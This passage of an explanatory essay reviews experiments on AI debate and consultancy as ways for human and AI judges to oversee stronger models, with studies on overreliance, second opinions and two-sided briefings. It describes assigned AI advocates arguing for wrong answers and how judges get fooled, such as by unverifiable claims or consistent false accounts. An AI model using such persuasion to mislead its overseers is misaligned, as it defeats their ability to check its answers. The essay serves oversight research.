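Verifying the quotations matters at least as much. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct. In their experiments, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments.

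Human judges seem to show the same pattern, since 81 percent of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the selected passages also helped judges, but the arguments did not. The benefit of opposed advocates may therefore come more from having two searchers go through the evidence with opposite aims than from what they say to each other. Such searching is the disclosure mechanism in Milgrom and Roberts's model. These experiments can't confirm this explanation, because neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave human judges the quotations without the arguments.

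Quotations in a briefing on the battery additive could be checked against the project log in the same way. But the log could contain errors from a faulty pressure sensor or a technician's mistaken note, and it may not include the decisive fact about the additive. The story has neither problem, because its text defines the plot and contains everything that bears on the answer.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

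Both studies found that debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy with their strongest advocates. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that such a result shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time, so judges were right in 60 percent of those sessions. Judges were right in 74 percent of all consultancy sessions. If those sessions were split evenly between honest and dishonest consultants, judges were right about 88 percent of the time with honest ones, slightly more often than the 84 percent for debate. All of debate's advantage therefore came from sessions in which the lone consultant argued for the wrong answer, and its value to a director depends on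 how often a real adviser does that.

The follow-up on self-play separated the benefit of hearing a second side from the benefit of the exchange between the two. It tested an AI judge with a single consultant, with double consultancy, in which each side makes its case without answering the other, and with debate. On the questions it classed as easy, accuracy was 73.5 percent with a single consultant, 82.2 percent with two and 82.5 percent with debate, so nearly all of the gain came from the second side. On hard questions the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 percent, and about two-fifths of the gain came from rebuttal.

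*Open consultancy*, an essay from 2024, proposes letting the adviser choose its side, and recommends this as the baseline that debate should have to beat. It argues that if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, an adviser trained to convince the judge will usually pick the right answer, even if truth is not its goal. A commenter objected that a lone adviser could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and that a non-expert could tell which was right only by seeing the two cases side by side.

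One of the debate experimenters replied that it is hard to see how much any format contributes when a judge can do well just by agreeing with the adviser. Starting every format at 50 percent makes the contribution visible, the experimenter argued, and consultancy was never intended as a practical way of getting answers. This is a good defence of using consultancy to measure what a format contributes, but not of using it to represent the adviser a director already has.

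Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and reject the judge's accuracy as the measure. They ask how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

log(p₁) − log(p₀)

where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the AI's answer when it argues for the right one, and p₀ is the same when it argues for the wrong one. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero, however accurate that judge happens to be with an honest AI. This is a sensible measure for training, where the point is to reward honesty. For a person who has to make one decision, accuracy is still what counts.

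When the text is hidden, even a comparison with judges who get no help favors debate, because almost any information about the story is better than none. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used AI judges, found that debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every task but had mixed results against direct answering when no text was hidden.

### Practised judges with no opinion

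The judges in these experiments had practice that few decision-makers get. A director who approves a bad additive, for example, may not find out for a year. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every session, ranked them on a leaderboard and held regular meetings about the debates that had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues began with 30 people and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges also had weeks of practice in earlier trials.

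The judges' skill mattered. The two best judges in the study with debate students were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time, so some of the others must have been well below the 84 percent average. A novice might do worse still. But accuracy varied less among judges in Khan and colleagues' debates than in their consultancies, which suggests that debate depends less on the judge's talent for interrogation.

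The judges also had no stake in the answer and almost no opinion about it beforehand. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds, as one would expect when the question is about the plot of an unfamiliar story. A director who has watched four additives fail begins further from even odds.

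## Does debate help when judges already hold beliefs and no text is hidden?

Suppose this director gives the new additive only a 20 percent chance of working, which is odds of one to four. After a debate that favours the additive, Bayes' rule says the odds should become

prior odds × a / (1 − a)

where a is how often readers with no prior opinion pick the right side in debates like this one. If a is 70 percent, the director's estimate should rise to about 37 percent, so the additive is still more likely to fail than to work. If a is 88 percent, as it was for Khan and colleagues' judges, the director should end up about 65 percent sure that it works. So a judge who hears a good case for the other side and keeps their opinion isn't necessarily being stubborn.

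People don't follow Bayes' rule very closely, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, the kind that UK AISI considers most dangerous for debate. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested judges with strong views. They also thought debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or on questions that draw on a large body of scientific knowledge.

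Two later experiments come closer to the director's situation. Their judges assessed claims about the real world and gave a verdict before and after hearing from the AI.

### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols.

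The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant with an assigned answer, and judged the claim again. The AI models received relevant sources to cite, which gave them some advantage in information. But the judges had lived through the pandemic, so they could draw on far more knowledge than someone asked about a story they had never read.

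The preprint of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancy sessions. The final ten-point gap between the formats is statistically significant (p < 0.01) and about the same size as the gap in the hidden-story experiments. However, debate raised judges' accuracy by only seven points, and three in ten verdicts after debate were still wrong. The preprint's human judges saw only COVID-19 claims, but the conference version also covers climate change.

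Accuracy rose with debate in both groups of judges, but with consultancy it rose only among sceptics. Among judges with mainstream views, it rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent with debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent with consultancy. Among sceptics, it rose from 62.0 to 69.0 percent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent with consultancy. Final accuracy was therefore higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The sceptics' gap is not significant (p = 0.2 in the main text). A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for it, but this is probably a mistake, since a simple test on the published percentages gives about 0.3.

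Debate raised accuracy by the same seven points for mainstream judges and sceptics, though Rahman and colleagues describe its benefits as greatest for mainstream judges. The difference came from consultancy, which misled mainstream judges and helped sceptics a little. Perhaps mainstream judges are readier to trust an adviser who cites scientific papers. The test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it could be due to chance.

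The two groups also began with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general opinion of the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether they would be right about a specific claim, such as the one about cloth masks. The study is good evidence that debate can help people with different outlooks, but weaker evidence that it corrects errors caused by those outlooks, because the sceptics made barely more errors than the other judges to begin with.

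### Losing a correct answer

Debate outperformed consultancy mostly because fewer judges abandoned a right answer. In the mainstream group, judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5 percent of sessions under either format. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions but 8.6 percent of debates. Among sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two formats.

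Debate protected judges most, compared with consultancy, when they were right but unsure. Judges who began with a correct answer and confidence of 40 or less out of 100 switched to a wrong answer 40.7 percent of the time after consultancy and 11.8 percent after debate. Those who began with a correct answer and confidence above 70 switched 26.7 percent of the time after consultancy and 13.1 percent after debate.

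Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy in correcting judges' mistakes. It corrected 61.5 percent of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33.3 percent of those held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of the high-confidence mistakes, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On these figures, a director who is 80 percent sure of a wrong answer would still be wrong after about two in three debates.

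The results for consultancy also allow a rough comparison with a more realistic adviser. The published breakdown implies that judges were right about 84 percent of the time after a consultant argued for the right answer, and about 37 percent of the time after one argued for the wrong answer. With an adviser who picks the right answer a fraction r of the time, a judge's expected accuracy would be

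0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)

When r is above about 70 percent, this exceeds the 70.1 percent that judges reached with debate. An adviser who is right 75 percent of the time would therefore beat debate on average, assuming people respond to a freely chosen argument as they did to an assigned one.

The director may still prefer the debate. An average doesn't show what happens when the adviser is wrong, and 37 percent is a bad result if the mistake sends a useless additive into production. The director may also not know how often the adviser is right about questions like this one. But if the adviser has a long record of being right nine times in ten, these numbers give little reason to add an opponent to every decision.

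Debate left judges better calibrated as well. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(c − o)²

where c is the judge's confidence as a fraction, and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. By this measure, the confidence they reported after a debate was only slightly more useful than a constant "50 percent", and after consultancy it was worse than that. They were overconfident in both formats, especially when they reported confidence above 80. Mainstream judges who began wrong and stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident after consultancy, compared with about 10 after debate.

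### Beliefs that lead to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues chose beliefs that would mislead judges. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror molecules. They first asked each participant for a general belief about one of them. For supersonic aircraft, the participant chose between the statements that such aircraft exist and that nobody has built a reliable one.

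Participants then chose between two answers to a more specific question. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the country funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft were never developed will naturally prefer the false answer. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

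The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, two of which involved group discussion. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice or carry over an impression from an earlier session. Most judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, took part in several sessions.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

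Before the debate, the judges were right 41.3 percent of the time, less often than the 50 percent expected from guessing. About half of them held a false general belief, and the researchers had written the false answers to fit such beliefs. Those judges were right only 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.7 percent for judges with a true general belief. Chance may also have lowered the starting point, because people with a false general belief in the consultancy group began at 37.5 percent.

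Judges' final answers were right in 53 of 92 cases, seven more than guessing would get on average. Coin flips would land at least that far from half about one time in six. The experiment shows that these judges improved, but it doesn't establish that they ended up better than guessing.

The debates did convey something to the judges, since guessing alone would not explain the improvement. If many judges were guessing, and happened to guess badly the first time, guessing again would pull their score back towards 50 percent. But it would also turn right answers wrong at the same rate as it turned wrong answers right. In this experiment, 19 of the 54 wrong answers became right, while only 4 of the 38 right answers became wrong.

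Accuracy rose most among judges with a false general belief, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, but more than half of them still gave the wrong answer after hearing both sides. Among judges with a true general belief, it rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Neither gain is significant by itself after correction.

Carro and colleagues compare each format with its own starting point and report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. Judges were right in 53 of 92 cases after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of roughly 0.3. A test on the size of the gains favours debate, with p at about 0.03 before any correction, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The evidence that debate beats consultancy therefore comes mainly from the larger COVID-19 experiment.

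### Does the lesson carry over?

Another 89 participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges could work this out if they had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners used to carry passengers, but not if they had only picked the better debater.

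Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first claim, before the debate, and 58.4 percent on the second, after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same in the ordinary debate condition. It may, but 58.4 percent is not significantly above chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and the second claim may have been easier for some judges. It is therefore unclear whether a debate can teach a director something about additives in general.

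### Facts that the judge cannot look up

Even the 70 percent that judges reached on COVID-19 claims is well below the 84 and 88 percent in the best hidden-story experiments, and 57.6 percent is far below. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that Carro and colleagues' judges could not check what the advocates told them. In a sample debate about supersonic flight, one advocate points out that Concorde, the British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and the other insists that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A web search would quickly settle this, but the instructions forbade outside sources.

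In the hidden-story experiments, judges at least had verified quotations. A director who can open the project log is likewise in a better position than someone who has only two confident accounts of aviation history. Carro and colleagues' advocates also had only 100 words per turn, and the judges read finished transcripts and could not ask questions, although Khan and colleagues had found that questions made no difference. The low score is therefore better evidence about debates with nothing to check than about debate in general.

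Judges' confidence also predicted accuracy less well. It rose by about ten points after debate and sixteen after consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy. In a larger sample that included judges from the group conditions, those who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the confident judges in Khan and colleagues' static debates. A director who acts only on confident verdicts would therefore be much less protected from error in Carro and colleagues' setting.

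Neither study tests the director's exact situation. Rahman and colleagues chose judges for their strong views, but these views barely affected accuracy. The beliefs of Carro and colleagues' judges strongly affected accuracy, but the judges' average confidence before the debate was under 60 out of 100. The director has a firm opinion on the question to be decided and may have defended it to colleagues for years.

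### What AI judges add

The two human studies also lacked a control group that got extra time to think without any AI, so some judges might have corrected themselves anyway. Some conditions in the experiments with AI judges do have the judge answer directly, and these experiments cover mathematics, logic and science questions that are harder to test on people.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, used AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the judges could not see the text containing the answer, all but the weakest did better with debate than when answering directly. Judges that could read the text did better still.

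When no text was hidden, whether debate helped depended on the judge. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than when it answered directly (p = 0.037), while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the advocates. Debate still beat consultancy in these tests, so beating consultancy doesn't show that a judge does better with debate than alone.

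The DeepMind researchers also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given itself. On questions with a hidden text, AI judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side had chosen its answer the same way. On the other questions, the two were about equal. Judges usually believed the lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they rejected many more of its wrong answers but also some more of its right ones. Calculations from the COVID-19 experiment show the same trade-off, with debate doing best when the lone adviser is often wrong.

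*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a newer study, tests AI judges on tasks with verifiable answers, such as code and logic. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it found that debate helps only when the advocates are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues also tested their debates on AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma 3 had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

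There are several reasons to doubt that such results predict what people will do. The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be confused by it. To imitate a person with a false belief, the researchers had to write the belief into the model's instructions. Sonnet 4 then moved further towards the false belief after a debate, from 13.1 to 8.1 percent correct, possibly by chance, whereas people with false beliefs moved towards the truth. The DeepMind researchers add that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models because developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly.

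Even when people and AI judges have the same average accuracy, they may be right about different things. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o as a judge was right after 69.8 percent of debates and people after 70.1 percent, but they gave the same verdict only 67.9 percent of the time. Two judges who are each right 70 percent of the time and make errors independently would agree 58 percent of the time. A briefing that developers tune until an AI judge does well could still fail with a human reader.

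Testing people directly on reasoning tasks would be better, but this has proved difficult. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes an attempt where people with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from AI debaters or a single consultant. The team ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form.

### The human experiments compared

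The table lists the experiments with human judges. Cells with an arrow give the same judges' accuracy before and after the AI's arguments. The other cells give only final accuracy. The tasks differ in difficulty, so comparisons within a row mean more than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Task | Judges | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
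| Parrish and colleagues, one argument each | Hard story questions, with 90 seconds to search the story | 194 crowd workers | Selected passages, no arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Story questions, with the story open to the judge | 16 selected freelancers | Selected passages, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Questions about a hidden story | 19 participants, mostly student debaters | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
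| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | Questions about a hidden story | Same pool | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about a hidden story | 21 selected and practised judges | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | COVID-19 claims | 34 people | Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | COVID-19 claims | 34 people | Consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
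| Carro and colleagues, same claim | Claims about unfamiliar technology | 92 people with debate, 80 with consultancy | Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, related claim | A second claim that the advocates had not debated | 89 people | Chance | 50% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

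## Does hearing both sides reduce deference to the AI?

A second advocate can make people less willing to accept an AI's answer without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to measure how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Correct decision | Overreliance |
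| The person rejects | Underreliance | Correct decision |

Suppose the director reviews 100 findings, 80 of them right, and accepts 90 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. The director then makes 74 correct decisions by accepting 72 right findings and rejecting 2 wrong ones. A briefing that makes the director warier of everything might lower both acceptance rates to 70 percent. Overreliance falls by 20 points, but the number of correct decisions drops to 62. A briefing that helps the director tell right findings from wrong ones might leave acceptance of right findings at 90 percent and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 50 percent. The director then makes 82 correct decisions, two more than by accepting every finding without reading it.

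Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for yes-or-no judgments, has a measure of discrimination:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of right findings the director accepts, and F is the share of wrong findings the director accepts. Z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The trusting and wary directors both score zero, while the discriminating one scores 1.28.

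A single adviser's explanation can make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, both when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about students' grades and other people's incomes. Those who also got a written explanation followed the prediction more often in both cases and were no more accurate. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), however, AI-written analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. The question for a two-sided briefing is whether it lowers acceptance mainly when the AI is wrong.

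### An AI that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues tested this with an AI that participants knew was usually but not always right. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The AI had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

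Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, without outside sources, and could revise their answer. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation, so they had a static two-sided briefing followed by something close to open consultancy.

The accounts of the experiment differ on which model wrote those arguments. In the full version, the introduction to the experiment names GPT-4, but the appendix names ChatGPT 3.5. The shorter version, which Recchia and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, names GPT-3.5 as the model participants questioned but doesn't make clear which model wrote the arguments. The appendix is probably right, since the researchers chose the topics by testing GPT-3.5 on them. Both models date from 2023, and current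 ones argue far better.

Reading both arguments reduced deference. Recchia and colleagues measured deference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives to the AI's answer. People who had read both arguments moved towards that answer by 1.07 on average, and those who had not moved by 1.60. A person who started at 50 percent would end at about 74 percent after the smaller shift and about 83 percent after the larger one.

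It is less clear that people who read both arguments were better at telling when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, these people were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. If the two groups did equally well when the AI was right, the published totals imply that about 46 percent of the people who read both arguments gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, compared with about 30 percent of the others.

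But the planned test for discrimination did not show a reliably larger drop in deference when the AI was wrong (p = 0.48). Both results can hold, because a verdict changes only when someone's confidence crosses 50 percent. A person who is 74 percent sure of a right answer instead of 83 percent still gives it, while someone only slightly confident in a wrong answer may switch.

Overall, people who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and those who did not were right 69 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, which was significantly better than the people who had not read the arguments (p = 0.003) but not significantly better than those who had (p = 0.37). This is weak evidence in the briefing's favour, because neither group did better than someone who always copied the AI.

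People who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 against 0.329. They were right at least as often as the other group, so they must have been less sure when right or more sure when wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the other group scored well by trusting an AI that was usually right, and that the result may not hold elsewhere.

In both groups, some of the apparent ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones came from the AI itself. In 72 cases, a person answered correctly although the AI had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. In another 40, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Catching contradictions works when the AI is clumsy, but a more capable AI might give a wrong account that is consistent.

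Recchia and colleagues' second experiment tested another way of helping people check an AI, which was to give them a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The 106 freelancers who took part saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again right 75 percent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got the list. It did not help, as accuracy was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it.

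In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took that as support for the answer. An opposing advocate would have offered some information against it. The AI-written questions often didn't lead people to any, and experts thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. A separate group of ten people who researched without seeing an AI answer were right 73 percent of the time, though the group was too small for this to be strong evidence.

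Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which any oversight format had outperformed open consultancy. The accuracy gains in the debate experiments were relative to assigned consultancy.

### A critic, a second opinion and two explanations

A simpler way to add opposition is to have the AI argue against the person's answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Recommender*, 2024) asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Unaided, people could do this with about 80 percent accuracy. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's input and answered again. A "recommender" AI gave its own answer and highlighted the words for and against it. An "analyzer" marked the evidence for and against every category without recommending one. A "devil's advocate" showed only evidence against the person's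 answer, even when the AI's own answer was the same.

When the AI was right 65 percent of the time, the devil's advocate reduced overreliance compared with the recommender but increased underreliance. Participants were most accurate with the analyzer, although only its difference from the devil's advocate was statistically significant. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, participants were most accurate with the recommender, and both alternatives increased underreliance. These results have limited relevance to a briefing because the evidence consisted of highlighted words, and because Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as overreliance when the AI was wrong, even if the person had chosen a third category.

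In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) added a second adviser instead. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's recommendation and, in most groups, a second opinion. Across two experiments with 944 people, a second opinion on every review reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to another person or to another AI made little difference.

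Lu and colleagues traced the disappointing accuracy partly to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, they let participants request second opinions. Those who did so at least once relied less on the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because participants chose whether to request a second opinion, this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

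An adviser who is free to agree gives some information just by disagreeing. But in an adversarial briefing, an advocate told to oppose a finding will object whether the finding is good or bad, so only the content of the objection should change the director's mind. A director who treats the page against the additive as an independent reviewer's rejection will turn down too many good findings.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested a setup very close to a static two-sided briefing. They had 80 people check claims that crowd workers had written from Wikipedia to fool other readers. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and another saw two explanations, one for each verdict. A third group saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows how often each group was right.

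| What people saw | When ChatGPT's own answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |

The second explanation sharply reduced overreliance, but it also led people to reject more right answers. On these figures, it hardly changed their ability to tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. If a verdict that matches ChatGPT's own answer counts as accepting it, d′, a measure of that ability, was about 0.74 with one explanation, 0.76 with two, and 0.91 for people who read the passages. Two explanations would give higher average accuracy than one only if ChatGPT were right less than 60 percent of the time, and it was right 78 percent of the time.

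People's comments suggest why the second explanation didn't help more. Most often, in 42 percent of cases, they decided which explanation was more convincing. For a claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by wins, one explanation repeated the false ranking and the other correctly said fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader with only the two texts couldn't check either one. In another 27 percent of cases, both explanations pointed to the same verdict, sometimes because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. Such agreement was a useful clue in 2023, but a stronger model would argue for whichever side it was given.

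### Evidence without a recommendation

If people tend to defer to an AI's recommendation, the AI could stop making one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). His *evaluative AI* gives evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the conclusion to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the person as also choosing which hypotheses to explore and when. This approach takes more effort, and some decision-makers may prefer a plain recommendation. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at large scale.

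In early experiments, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that showing people evidence for and against hypotheses increased accuracy and reduced reliance compared with giving them a recommendation. Underreliance increased slightly. Unlike an adversarial briefing, this format has no advocates trying to win. But both formats show a person the case for and against an answer, so tests of one are relevant to the other.

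Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people wanted before saying yes. They showed 290 people puzzles with 16 words each and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people had no AI help, while others had help from a system that was right 70 percent of the time. Benk and Miller calculated d′ and also the decision threshold,

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

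where H is now the share of real themes that a person accepted and F the share of false ones. A lower c means that the person says yes on less evidence.

Compared with having no AI, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, while evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they told real themes from false ones. People who saw only the evidence took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation.

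Another group got a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. Their threshold was still 0.21 lower than with no AI, so access to the alternatives did not undo the recommendation's effect. This is a problem for a director who already knows what the AI found, because a briefing can add the case against the finding but can no longer withhold it.

The best result for evaluative AI comes from a legal task. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the legal provision each one broke. For one group of 150, the AI recommended a provision and gave reasons. For another 150, it listed arguments for and against several provisions without selecting any. Each person saw one post where the AI was right and one where the researchers had made it wrong.

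When the AI was wrong, people chose the right provision 74 percent of the time with the two-sided arguments and 46 percent with the recommendation. When it was right, the figures were 82 and 86.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on these figures, the arguments would lead to more correct choices on average unless the AI was right more than about 86 percent of the time. Unlike the second explanation in the fact-checking experiment, the arguments seem to have made people substantially better at telling when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

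However, the way Sekwenz and colleagues built the errors may have helped. In the recommendation, they highlighted the wrong provision and explained why it applied. In the two-sided version, they gave the same provision stronger support and played down the alternatives. Many of the other provisions had minimal or placeholder text, which may have made it easier to narrow the choice. An AI that actually misreads a post may not produce a usable argument for the right provision.

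The arguments helped most against plausible mistakes, where the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. They helped much less when the wrong provision was irrelevant to the post, a mistake people caught more often anyway. They did not improve the reasons people wrote for a report. Independent raters scored these no higher than the reasons written by people who had a recommendation or no AI. The director might likewise reach a better decision without being able to defend it any better.

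In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning argue over the hypotheses. That would bring evaluative AI much closer to a debate, but the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

### When the verdict goes against the AI

Even a good judge should sometimes side with the AI after it loses a debate. Take an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and a judge who decides debates with 88 percent accuracy, as Khan and colleagues' judges did. Over 1,000 findings, their decisions would look like this on average:

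| | The AI is right (950) | The AI is wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict for the AI | 836 | 6 |
| Verdict against the AI | 114 | 44 |

The judge rules against the AI 158 times, and the AI is right in 114 of those cases, or about 72 percent. A director who always followed the verdict would be right 88 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one who ignored the debates and always sided with the AI.

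In general, if the AI is right with probability r and the judge with probability j, the chance that the AI is right after an adverse verdict is

r(1 − j) / [r(1 − j) + (1 − r)j]

This formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the AI's, meaning the judge is 88 percent accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. But a question that misleads the AI may also mislead the judge. In Si and colleagues' study, participants who saw two opposing explanations were right 73 percent of the time when ChatGPT was right but only 56 percent when it was wrong. If the judge in the example were right only 60 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, the AI would still be right in about 79 percent of the cases where the judge ruled against it.

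A judge who was better at catching the AI's errors wouldn't help much. Even if the judge caught all 50 errors, the 114 mistaken rejections would remain, and the AI would have been right 70 percent of the times the judge rejected its answer. The director needs a judge who rarely rejects a right answer.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious and the judge's errors are independent of the AI's, overruling the AI based on the verdict alone makes sense only when the judge is more accurate than the AI. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, the judges' confident verdicts were right 94 percent of the time. Even if a verdict that reliable contradicted an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the AI would still be right in about 55 percent of such disagreements.

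Wrongly accepting a finding rarely costs the same as wrongly rejecting it, though. In the original example, an adverse verdict raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 5 percent to 28 percent. The director should then reject the finding if wrongly accepting it would cost more than about 2.6 times as much as wrongly rejecting it. Putting a useless additive into pilot production might well cost that much more.

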